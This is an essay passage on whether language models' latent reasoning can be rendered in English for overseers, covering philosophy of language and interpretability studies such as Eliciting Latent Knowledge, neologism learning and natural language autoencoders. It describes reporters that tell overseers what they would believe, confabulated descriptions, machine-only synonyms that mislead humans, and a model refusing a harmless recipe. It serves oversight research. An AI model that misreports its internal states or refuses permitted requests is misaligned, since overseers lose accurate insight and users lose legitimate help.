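Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' idea of a computation that corresponds to no word could cover very different cases. The computation might involve a concept that nobody has named, a shade or shape that is easy to show but hard to describe, or a step that isn't a claim about anything, so there is nothing to translate. How much an overseer loses depends on which of these a latent thought contains.

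### A concept, a shade and a volume control

Every human language has words for many concepts that other languages don't name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, cite the Dutch "gezelligheid", a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company, and the Korean "jeong", an affection that develops only over time. English has no word for either, but a short explanation conveys roughly what they mean, and English could borrow both words, as it borrowed "Schadenfreude". A model might likewise have a concept that English can express in a phrase but not in a single word, such as "a premise that the user believes and the evidence contradicts".

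A particular shade of green is harder to convey. Computers commonly use six-character codes to identify about 16.8 million colours, and the code 3A7F5C specifies one muted green exactly. A reader can see the shade by typing the code into a drawing program, but most people cannot tell from the code alone how the colour looks. A shape partway through a rotation can be hard to convey for the same reason. "A cube turned 37 degrees about its vertical axis" is accurate, but the equivalent text for a complicated shape would be a table of coordinates, and few people could picture the shape from it.

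Suppose one component of a hidden state only halves whatever the next layer adds. It represents nothing outside the model and can't be true or false, so it has no content to translate. An engineer can still write "this component halves the next layer's contribution", which is a faithful rendering because it correctly describes the component's role. Subtraction, which rarely showed up in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's projections, may be a similar case.

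### Whatever can be meant, and whatever is true or false

The most optimistic view in the philosophy of language is John Searle's claim in *Speech Acts* (1969) that "whatever can be meant can be said", which he takes to be true by definition. If a language can't express something, its speakers can in principle add new terms or other devices, so they could name any concept that lacks a word. But Searle warns that the principle doesn't guarantee that anyone else will understand what a speaker says, and a rendering is useful only if its reader understands it. The principle also applies only to what speakers mean. Nobody means anything by the 400th number in a latent thought, so we can't infer from the principle that its content can be said.

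Jerrold Katz's principle of effability holds that any natural language can express any proposition, meaning any claim that is true or false. The principle doesn't depend on a speaker's intentions. Katz thought that when people feel lost for words, the fault lies in their use of the language rather than in the language itself. According to *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024), nobody can prove the principle, but a single counterexample would refute it, and every attempt to find one has failed.

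Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, is less confident about Katz's claim that anything said in one language can be translated into any other without loss of meaning. Linguists have proposed several counterexamples. Enos thinks they seriously damage the claim as Katz worded it, but finds it unclear whether a slightly weaker principle would survive. A weaker principle would be enough for an overseer, who can tolerate some loss. But both versions apply only to propositions, such as "Route A has a weight of 0.5", and not to a shade of green or a volume control.

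Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, also considers whether some truths are beyond anything that creatures like us could think or say. If a model represented such a truth, we could coin a word for it, but no human could understand that word. Nobody could state an example, because stating it would show that people can grasp it. The evidence would have to be indirect, such as a model that keeps making good decisions that experts can't learn to anticipate, however many they study.

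### Experience that is finer than our concepts

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske explains how a picture differs from a sentence. Someone who hears "the cup has coffee in it" learns that fact and nothing more specific about the cup. A photograph carries the same fact but also shows how full the cup is, its shape and how dark the coffee looks. Dretske calls the sentence's way of carrying the fact digital and the photograph's analog. In his account, forming a belief from perception means extracting one fact in digital form and dropping the rest.

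A latent thought may well be analog in this sense. The fact that route A is ahead may be present only as part of a vector that also encodes how far ahead it is and how B compares with C. Dretske thought that a sentence with all the information in a typical photograph would have to be extremely complex, but he didn't conclude that words can't capture a picture. His distinction therefore better supports the view that renderings may be long than the view that they may not exist.

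Gareth Evans raised a different problem in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). People can tell apart far more shades of color than they can name, and Evans doubted that anyone has a separate concept for each. Christopher Peacocke made the same point about shape. Someone who sees a mountain as jagged sees a much more specific outline than the word "jagged" conveys. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke proposed describing the content of such an experience by listing the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that would make the experience correct.

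Peacocke's proposal suggests that Evans's point is less of a threat to renderings than it first appears. Evans and Peacocke argue that a perceiver can have an experience without the concepts needed to describe it. Someone else may have those concepts. A geometer could specify a mountain's outline to the nearest metre even if the hiker looking at it knows no geometry. Similarly, a model may be unable to report what its latent thought represents because it has no concept for it, while a researcher with better instruments could describe it correctly.

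John McDowell replied to Evans in *Mind and World* (1994). A person looking at a shade can think "that shade", and McDowell argues that this phrase expresses a concept as fine-grained as the experience. It counts as a concept only if the person can recognise the shade again, at least for a short time after the sample is gone.

This may be a good answer to Evans, who was asking what the perceiver can think, but it is little help to a reader who can't see the sample. "Paint the door that shade" is useless in a letter unless the writer encloses a paint card. An overseer who reads "the model is in that state" has the same problem, because people can't perceive a vector of 4,096 numbers the way they perceive a colour or a shape.

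However, an overseer can sometimes be given samples, much as a paint card gives samples of color. If a vector represents a style of prose or a type of mistake in code, a rendering can quote ten passages that produce the state and ten similar ones that don't. The reader can learn the pattern from these passages without having a name for it. Unlike a sample of green, the passages are text, so they can be part of the rendering. If the state represents a rotating shape, a program might turn it into a drawing, which would help the overseer but would no longer be a rendering in words.

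### Too few translations, or too many

Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could recognise a wholly untranslatable language. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argues that we work out what people believe and what their words mean at the same time, by assuming that most of their beliefs are ones we would consider true. If that never works for some activity, we have no evidence that the activity is speech. Even partial failure is hard to interpret, because an odd remark may reflect an odd concept or just an odd belief.

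Davidson's argument is a reason to be careful with the word "thought" in "latent thought". If researchers could translate nothing in a vector, they would have little reason to say that it contains beliefs or concepts. They could still see later layers use the vector, which would show that it is part of the computation. Such a vector might affect the output without representing anything, as a volume control does, and an overseer would still have to worry about its effects.

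In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine described a problem of too many translations. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because the two are always present together and pointing at one means pointing at the other. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but that requires translating "is the same as", and the linguist can adjust that translation so that "gavagai" can still mean "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

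Researchers can do more with a hidden state than Quine's linguist could do with a speaker, because they can copy it, edit it and observe every later layer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ruled out a rival reading of the medals problem just by changing the numbers in the question. A follower of Quine could answer that some rivals would survive every possible intervention, but those rivals would agree on what the model does in every situation, so an overseer could rely on any of them. Quine gives us a reason to doubt that a state has only one correct rendering, but it could still have several faithful ones.

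Rivals are more dangerous when they agree on every case anyone has checked but differ on one that matters. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, poses this problem by describing an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A second model, called the reporter, reads the first one's hidden states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

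Two kinds of reporter would get all those cases right. A direct translator states what the AI's hidden states represent. A human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and states that. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is still there. Training can't favour the direct translator unless it includes cases in which people would be fooled, and people can't label those cases correctly.

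Ordinary words can state the truth in this example, so the difficulty is finding it. The problem is worse for contents that have no name. A reporter trained on human answers would tend to replace whatever it couldn't name with the nearest human belief, and the result would read smoothly. A description made up entirely of familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that the state contains only familiar concepts.

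### The space between the words

One argument against translating latent thoughts into words starts from the fact that they can be far from any word's embedding. A model's word embeddings are a few tens of thousands of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If GPT-2's 50,257 embeddings pointed in random directions, a randomly chosen vector of 768 numbers would typically be about 80 degrees from the nearest one, close to a right angle. Real embeddings cluster, so the angle would differ.

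This is a good argument against one-word translations. It is much weaker against descriptions, because a sentence isn't limited to one point. There are about 10⁹² ways to choose 25 different words from GPT-2's vocabulary, ignoring order. We can therefore infer little about gaps between sentences from gaps between single words, though this doesn't prove that every vector has a description that fits it. We also don't know whether the empty regions contain anything worth translating, since the model may respond to most vectors there with nonsense.

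Research on invented words tests this more directly. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and models divide up the world differently, and that people who want to understand AI should coin new words for the models' concepts. Their method adds one entry to a model's vocabulary and trains only that entry's embedding. The trained embedding is a vector that no existing word has, and it enters the model where a word's embedding would, as a Coconut thought does.

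In one experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a new word to stand for a model's own concept of a good response. Gemma, a small open model from Google, scored several of its own responses to each instruction, and the researchers adjusted the word's embedding to favour the highest-scoring response over the lowest. When prompts asked for a response that was "extremely" that word, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when prompts asked for the opposite. Gemma refused one of these opposite requests, for a tiramisu recipe, on safety grounds. The effect is small and comes from a small demonstration. The researchers also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

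Their argument is mostly about convenience, although their title suggests that existing words are inadequate. They accept that natural language may be able to describe any concept in a long and cumbersome text, but they object that people can't easily think or talk with such descriptions. For example, someone who had to define a house at every mention would struggle to invent the word "houseboat".

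### Asking a model what a new word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions can replace an invented word. They trained new words for seven kinds of response, such as single-sentence answers, flattery and wrong answers, and asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, to explain each word in English, though it had never seen a definition. They then replaced the new word in the prompt with the explanation and measured how far the model's behaviour moved from its usual style towards the training examples.

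| Kind of response | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

(A score above 100% means that the behaviour was stronger than in the training examples.)

So in most cases a description worked nearly as well as a vector that had no word of its own, while a single word usually did much worse. We should expect this gap between the last two columns if the space between words holds contents that have no name but can be described. However, the researchers chose concepts that people already have, and a concept that a model developed for itself might be harder to describe.

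In the "like" case, the model didn't produce a description that worked well, even though "uses the word 'like' very often" is simple and complete. A person could have written that after looking at a few responses. The 32% therefore reflects the model's limited ability to report on the vector, and it isn't evidence of a limit on what English can express.

A result from Hewitt and colleagues gives more reason for caution. They asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and it offered "lack". Requesting "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it has the intended effect on the models but misleads a human reader. It resembles the private codes in Dingeto's toy models in that respect.

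Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. English can identify this property by reference to the stronger model, but that description doesn't explain what such responses are like. The property is probably closer to a real machine concept than flattery is.

### Teaching a concept through chess positions

A person may be able to learn a machine's concept even if nobody can define it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. They searched its hidden states for vectors associated with the plans it chose. They kept those that helped another AI program learn to play the same way and that contained information present in AlphaZero's games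 but not in human ones. For each one, they selected positions that expressed it strongly.

Four leading grandmasters each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

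With 12 or 16 puzzles in each round, these gains amount to five, three, two and one more correct answers. Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 out of 52. That is encouraging, but all four saw AlphaZero's calculations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice alone or from a possibly easier second set of puzzles. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

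Schut and colleagues write that communicating such concepts may require new language, and that they avoided this need by relying on the players' ability to generalise from examples. They could still say a fair amount about the concepts afterwards. They describe one as combining three things: improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where most players would have put it straight away. The advanced pawn leaves the black king exposed and makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

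The general description wouldn't tell anyone which move to play, and the explanation of the bishop move covers only one position. The players had to learn the pattern that connects them from the examples. But chess positions can be written in standard notation, so a text could contain both the description and the examples. For a grandmaster, that text would be a better rendering than any definition, though it would convey almost nothing to someone who doesn't play chess.

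Teaching didn't always work. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples. Two puzzles are too few to determine which, so the failure isn't evidence that people can't grasp the concept.

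### What a model is ready to say

These studies look at concepts one at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published in July 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tries to measure how much of a model's internal activity is in a form that the model could put into words. Its title refers to a theory that most brain activity is automatic and a small part of it enters a shared workspace, where speech, planning and many other processes can use it.

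Their method, the Jacobian lens, refines the vocabulary projection. It measures how a slight change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the state at the top of the model, both at that position and at later ones, $t'$. They average this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

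Here $W$ is the matrix that scores words, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. An ordinary vocabulary projection leaves out $J_\ell$, and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. The average picks out the words that a state tends to make the model produce at some point, even if they never appear in the current answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

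Typically, about 25 of these word vectors were active at any one point in the middle layers. Together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activity the J-space.

To find out what the J-space does, they removed the ten most active word vectors at each position, across a range of layers, but spared the words the model was about to say. In tests on 14 tasks, the model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, classify its sentiment, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. It got much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on school mathematics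 problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results instead.

The contents of the other 90% may still be expressible in words. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. The researchers set up an exchange that would turn any count in the forties into one in the sixties, but the line breaks didn't move. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. The sentence "The line is 46 characters long" therefore expresses a content that the model uses without preparing to say it. Much of the activity outside the J-space seems to be similar bookkeeping, such as tracking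 grammatical features, and a linguist would have names for much of it.

### Is deliberate reasoning the sayable part?

If these results extend to latent reasoners, the outlook for translation is good. An overseer usually cares more about a model's plans and inferences than about how it tracks line lengths. On this account, those plans and inferences depend on a small part of the model's state, where each direction already corresponds to a word.

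The strongest support comes from an experiment on 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The researchers found the model's representation of that step without using the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation. Swapping it for the equivalent part of another concept's representation changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant word vectors fixed, so that effect also passed mostly through the J-space.

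Every intermediate step in that experiment's questions had a name, such as "China", so the experiment can't reveal reasoning that passes through a concept with no name. Circularity is a weaker objection. The method selects directions for their effect on words and then finds that they affect words, but that alone wouldn't explain why removing those directions ruins performance on some tasks and not others.

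The lens can't find such a concept directly either, because, like the vocabulary projection, it shows only single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", a type of attack on a model, appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A more abstract concept may be spread thinly over many words. For example, after the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", and the reader had to guess what they had in common. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are combined, so it couldn't distinguish "Anna with the knife" from "Boris with the knife" if all three words were active. At some positions the top words made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a single-word name or contents that they failed to recognise.

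Some of the failed exchanges may have the same cause. In a test with countries, months, animals and numbers, exchanging word vectors produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "four" doesn't line up with the vector for the word.

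Outside confirmation is limited so far. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, comment on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but their commentary grew out of discussions with one of the Anthropic researchers and isn't a replication. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

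The main difficulty in applying this study to latent reasoners is that all the Claude models in it produce text and reason in text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may be why the workspace they found consists of words. If a model can act only by producing words, it is useful for its intermediate results to be in a form that is easy to turn into words. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Translating contents like the rotating shape would then become a practical problem.

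By the same reasoning, when a model passes vectors to itself for many steps, each vector has less need to stay close to a word. But the model must still answer in words at the end, and the latent reasoners that researchers have decoded so far learned from written solutions. A model that learned to reason in vectors with little help from text would be a much better test. If researchers removed the word-like part of its latent thoughts and it could still solve problems with several steps, its deliberate reasoning would no longer be confined to that part.

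## How much of a hidden state survives translation into English today?

Vocabulary projections and the Jacobian lens produce lists of single words, so they can't show how much a full description of a hidden state would convey. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write several short passages about each state, and their reconstruction score measures how much of the state a second model can recover from the text. The scores look high, but descriptions full of errors can also score high.

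### Training a translator without a dictionary

No one can supply correct translations of hidden states for an NLA to learn from, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model they want to study. They prompt one copy, the verbaliser, to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. They insert the hidden state into the prompt in place of a word's embedding, much as Coconut does with its latent thoughts. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the state. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its own hidden state at the last word into a guess at the original state.

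Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer vector in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, which uses summaries as stand-ins for translations. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage cut off at a random point and summarises the information a model would need there to predict the next words. For a passage on Korean history cut off at "Annals of the Jos", one item in the summary is that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. The verbaliser learns to write such summaries from the hidden state at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns to produce that state from the summary. At this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

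Reinforcement learning then takes over from the summaries. The verbaliser writes descriptions of a state $h$, and the reconstructor turns each description $z$ into a vector $\hat h(z)$. Each description earns the reward

$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write texts that lead to small errors. The reconstructor goes on learning from the new descriptions at the same time.

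This reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned to gibberish while the score kept rising. So training also includes a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's word choices move away from those it made just after the warm start. The readable English comes from the summaries and the penalty, and the reward only favours some readable texts over others.

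### What a score of 0.6 to 0.8 means

The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.75, the average squared error is a quarter of what it would be if the reconstructor always returned the average state. Distance is the square root of squared error, so a typical reconstruction is still about half as far from the true state as the average state is.

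Variation is also a poor guide to importance. In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the word-like part of a hidden state made up at most 10% of the variation, yet the models depended on it to answer questions with an unstated intermediate step. A text could score about 0.9 without capturing that part, and one that captured only that part could score no more than about 0.1.

The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of what a reader could infer from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the three models make this comparison hard to interpret. Within a single model, too, better reconstruction may add little that a reader can use. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on one of the tests, text classification, rose only from 83% to 86% over the whole of reinforcement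 learning.

The researchers scale all vectors to the same length before comparing them, so the score doesn't measure whether a description conveys the original vector's length. Each NLA also reads the state at only one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model in these three cases, and at one position at a time. The model itself can use the states from every layer at all earlier positions.

The rhyming experiment suggests that the choice of layer matters. In the version described earlier, editing the description changed the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time. The researchers could choose how hard to push the state, so this success shows only that the text captured the plan's direction, not its strength. In a stricter test, they replaced the state with the vector rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced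 "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the plan. They suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at a different layer or extend over several positions, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

### Right themes, wrong details

The NLA description used in the rhyming experiment was right about the rabbit but contained many errors about the text. Opus 4.6 had read only a request for a couplet and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description quoted lines that weren't in the text, such as "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick", and a nonexistent heading, "Foolish poetry!"

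This pattern is typical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, and that supposed quotations and other fine details were the least reliable. False claims were usually still related to the subject. For example, an NLA's description of a state from a passage on Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

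The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs trained. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Another language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the original passage. But here the share of claims that the passage contradicted or didn't support rose as reconstruction improved, ending between 78% and 84%. In four NLAs that the original team had released for open models, the share was between 76% and 93%.

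The same descriptions were informative enough that a judge model could use them alone to pick a passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. During training, they also became better at distinguishing passages that differ in only one respect, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Even an invented detail can be useful. If a description names the wrong king from the right dynasty, both a reader and the reconstructor can infer which dynasty the passage is about.

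The figures from Lek and colleagues probably overstate how much of each description is wrong about the state, because a state can contain things that the passage doesn't. For example, before Opus 4.6 wrote its second line, the text would not have supported a claim that it was planning to use "rabbit", although this was the most valuable claim in the description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls such claims "implausible" rather than "false", because nobody knows what the underlying computation is. But anyone can confirm that a quotation is invented by checking it against the passage.

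### Does the reconstructor notice a false claim?

In Denamganaï's comparisons, an NLA's reconstructor always distinguished a state's own description from those of other conversations, but barely distinguished it from copies containing false claims. Another model made these copies by altering one, two or four claims, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor matched the state to the original description only 56% to 64% of the time, and the number of altered claims made little difference. For one altered claim, the margin of error included the 50% expected by chance.

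Errors in the original descriptions, which the test counted as true, may explain much of this result. Lek and colleagues found that the passage supported only about 7% of claims from a released NLA on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, though they used different texts. If only one in five of the original claims in Denamganaï's test was true, a reconstructor that was always right on those claims and at chance on the rest would score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%, which is roughly what Denamganaï found. The percentages therefore don't show that the reconstructor is insensitive to whether a claim is true.

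The distances are better evidence because they don't depend on which claims were true. The reconstructor's vector was typically 22 degrees away from the real state. Altering one claim increased that angle by 0.06 degrees on average, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Training with a reconstructor that responds this weakly to a changed claim can do little to make the verbaliser get each claim right.

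One possible reason is that the state doesn't contain the detail. Dingeto's audit replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives and found that the reconstruction depended on about 2% of them. It also looked for the facts themselves using probes, simple classifiers trained to read one kind of information directly from a hidden state. From a single position, the probes recovered the general topic with about 18% accuracy and specific facts with about 6%, on a scale where 0% is chance. Much of the detail in a description of that state may therefore be the verbaliser's guesswork.

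Dingeto distinguishes a storage gap, where the state lacks the content, from a readout gap, where the state holds the content but the description fails to convey it. The toy models, whose true content was known exactly, also had readout gaps. In one made-up marketplace scenario, probes could read certain facts 55% to 72% of the time, while the descriptions stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. A faithful description should leave out what the state doesn't contain, but it is incomplete if it leaves out something important that a probe can read.

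### Giving credit for what a text rules out

Part of the trouble lies in asking the reconstructor for one best guess. If both the state $H$ and the guess $u$ have length 1, the smallest average squared error it can achieve after reading a text $z$ is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2\mid z\big]=2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the states that the text might describe. The score depends on nothing but that average, which is why "It is horizontal" earned nothing in the earlier example of a state that points left, right, up or down. The average is zero and the error is 2 with or without the text.

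Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the state as well as the text. The blurred copy is

$$x=a\,h+b\,\varepsilon,\qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ and $b$ set how much of the original remains. The reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose that the true state points right and the blurred copy lies halfway between right and up. Without a description, the best guess is a compromise between the two directions. The word "horizontal" eliminates up, so the guess moves towards the true state and the error falls.

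The verbaliser's reward is the sum of these improvements over many noise levels. The text helps mainly by identifying the broad region that contains the state when the noise is heavy, and by settling finer differences when it is light. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the text, the total is a lower bound on $\log p(h\mid z)$, the log-probability that a reader of the text would assign to the actual state. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" gets a reward of about $\log 2$, or one bit, which is the information gained by halving the number of candidates.

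This is closer to a measure of completeness than FVE is. The information that a text $Z$ carries about a state $H$ is

$$I(H;Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(H\mid Z)-\log p(H)\big]$$

and it grows whenever the text narrows the range of possible states, even if their average stays put. A text would be complete, relative to a tolerance, once every state still compatible with it was close enough to the real one. The levels of noise offer a natural way to set that tolerance. Lek and colleagues use the measure to train the verbaliser, however, and not to work out what share of a state has come through. It also gives equal credit for distinctions that the model uses and distinctions that it ignores.

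In their experiments, Flow-NLA reduced confabulation at little cost to what a judge could learn from the text:

| Model | Claims without support, standard NLA | Claims without support, Flow-NLA | Continuation identified, standard NLA | Continuation identified, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

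The descriptions also had fewer contradictions and unclear sentences. Most claims still lacked support, though, and neither the old reward nor the new one requires it. Lek and colleagues warn that the reward may not account for the whole improvement, because the two set-ups differed in other ways. They also relied on automated judges.

### Changing the model instead of the translator

Dingeto tried two ways of repairing the standard method, and neither worked. Rewarding the verbaliser for claims the reconstruction depended on led it to merge and rearrange sentences, which raised the reward without making individual claims more reliable. Training the model itself to keep its states close to their reconstructions removed information that probes could previously read.

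The method that worked, RECAP, trains the model to keep chosen facts easy to read. It attaches small linear predictors to a hidden layer, which must recover those facts from the state while the model learns to predict text. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

where the first term is the model's usual error at predicting words, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets how much the facts count. In the toy models, newly trained NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time and the private codes disappeared, with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict text.

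The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 content words and trained the model to keep a record of which of them had recently appeared. A fresh probe could then detect almost perfectly whether a word had appeared, and any harm to text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the harm was clearly measurable. Of the words an NLA named as being in the text, 44% to 46% had appeared there, compared with about 6% for an NLA on a model without the extra training. A probe set to find the same share of words as the NLA was right about 80% of the time.

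So even when a state clearly contains something that has a name, the NLA may fail to state it. RECAP covers only content chosen in advance, and the effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. The model may store the facts without relying on them, since swapping the relevant states barely changed its behaviour. Still, the experiment shows that how readily a state translates depends partly on how developers train the model, and isn't determined by the use of vectors alone. A developer could try the same approach on a latent reasoner, with predictors that recover intermediate results from each latent thought, but Dingeto tested only models that produce text.

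### What is in the part that doesn't come through?

An FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. Some of this may be noise, meaning variation that no later step uses. Some may be detail that didn't fit in the text, because the original NLAs write fewer than 500 tokens per state. Some may be content that no words can express. Some may be content with a good English description that the verbaliser hasn't learned to write or the reconstructor hasn't learned to use.

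Translations may well lose information because they are too short. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If the variation were random and spread evenly over all of them, information theory implies that halving the squared error would take at least 3,584 ÷ 2 = 1,792 bits. At the earlier ceiling of 16.6 bits a word, that is 108 words, and real English would need several times as many. Raising the FVE from 0.75 to 0.875 might then take several hundred extra words, and the same number again would raise it only to about 0.94. Real states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the first gains take fewer words and the later ones take more. In either case, if a state holds a long list of details that English can express, we should expect the FVE to rise slowly as the translation gets longer.

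Researchers could help separate these explanations by training NLAs with limits of, say, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and recording where the FVE levels off. They would also have to test whether the remainder matters, by putting each reconstruction into the model in place of the original state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

| What the remainder contains | FVE as the text grows | Behaviour without the remainder |
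|---|---|---|
| Noise | Levels off | Unchanged |
| Detail the text had no room for | Keeps rising, more and more slowly | Changes if the detail matters |
| Content without words | Levels off | Changes |
| Content that this NLA fails to convey | Levels off, but rises with better training or a different NLA | Changes if the content matters |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their NLAs can't copy out the whole passage the model was reading, because the training passages are longer than the token limit on the NLA's text. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, an NLA might copy the whole passage, which would raise the FVE without describing the state any better. The researchers would have to lengthen the passages along with the limit and check for copying and private codes at every length.

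Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small test in the opposite direction, shortening finished descriptions to two or three sentences, and the FVE dropped substantially. The reconstructor had therefore been using more than the main point of each text, but this doesn't show how much a text longer than 500 tokens would help.

There is better evidence that training isn't finished. In the original NLAs, each doubling of the training steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors raised it from 0.38 to 0.71. A longer run would probably recover some of what is still missing.

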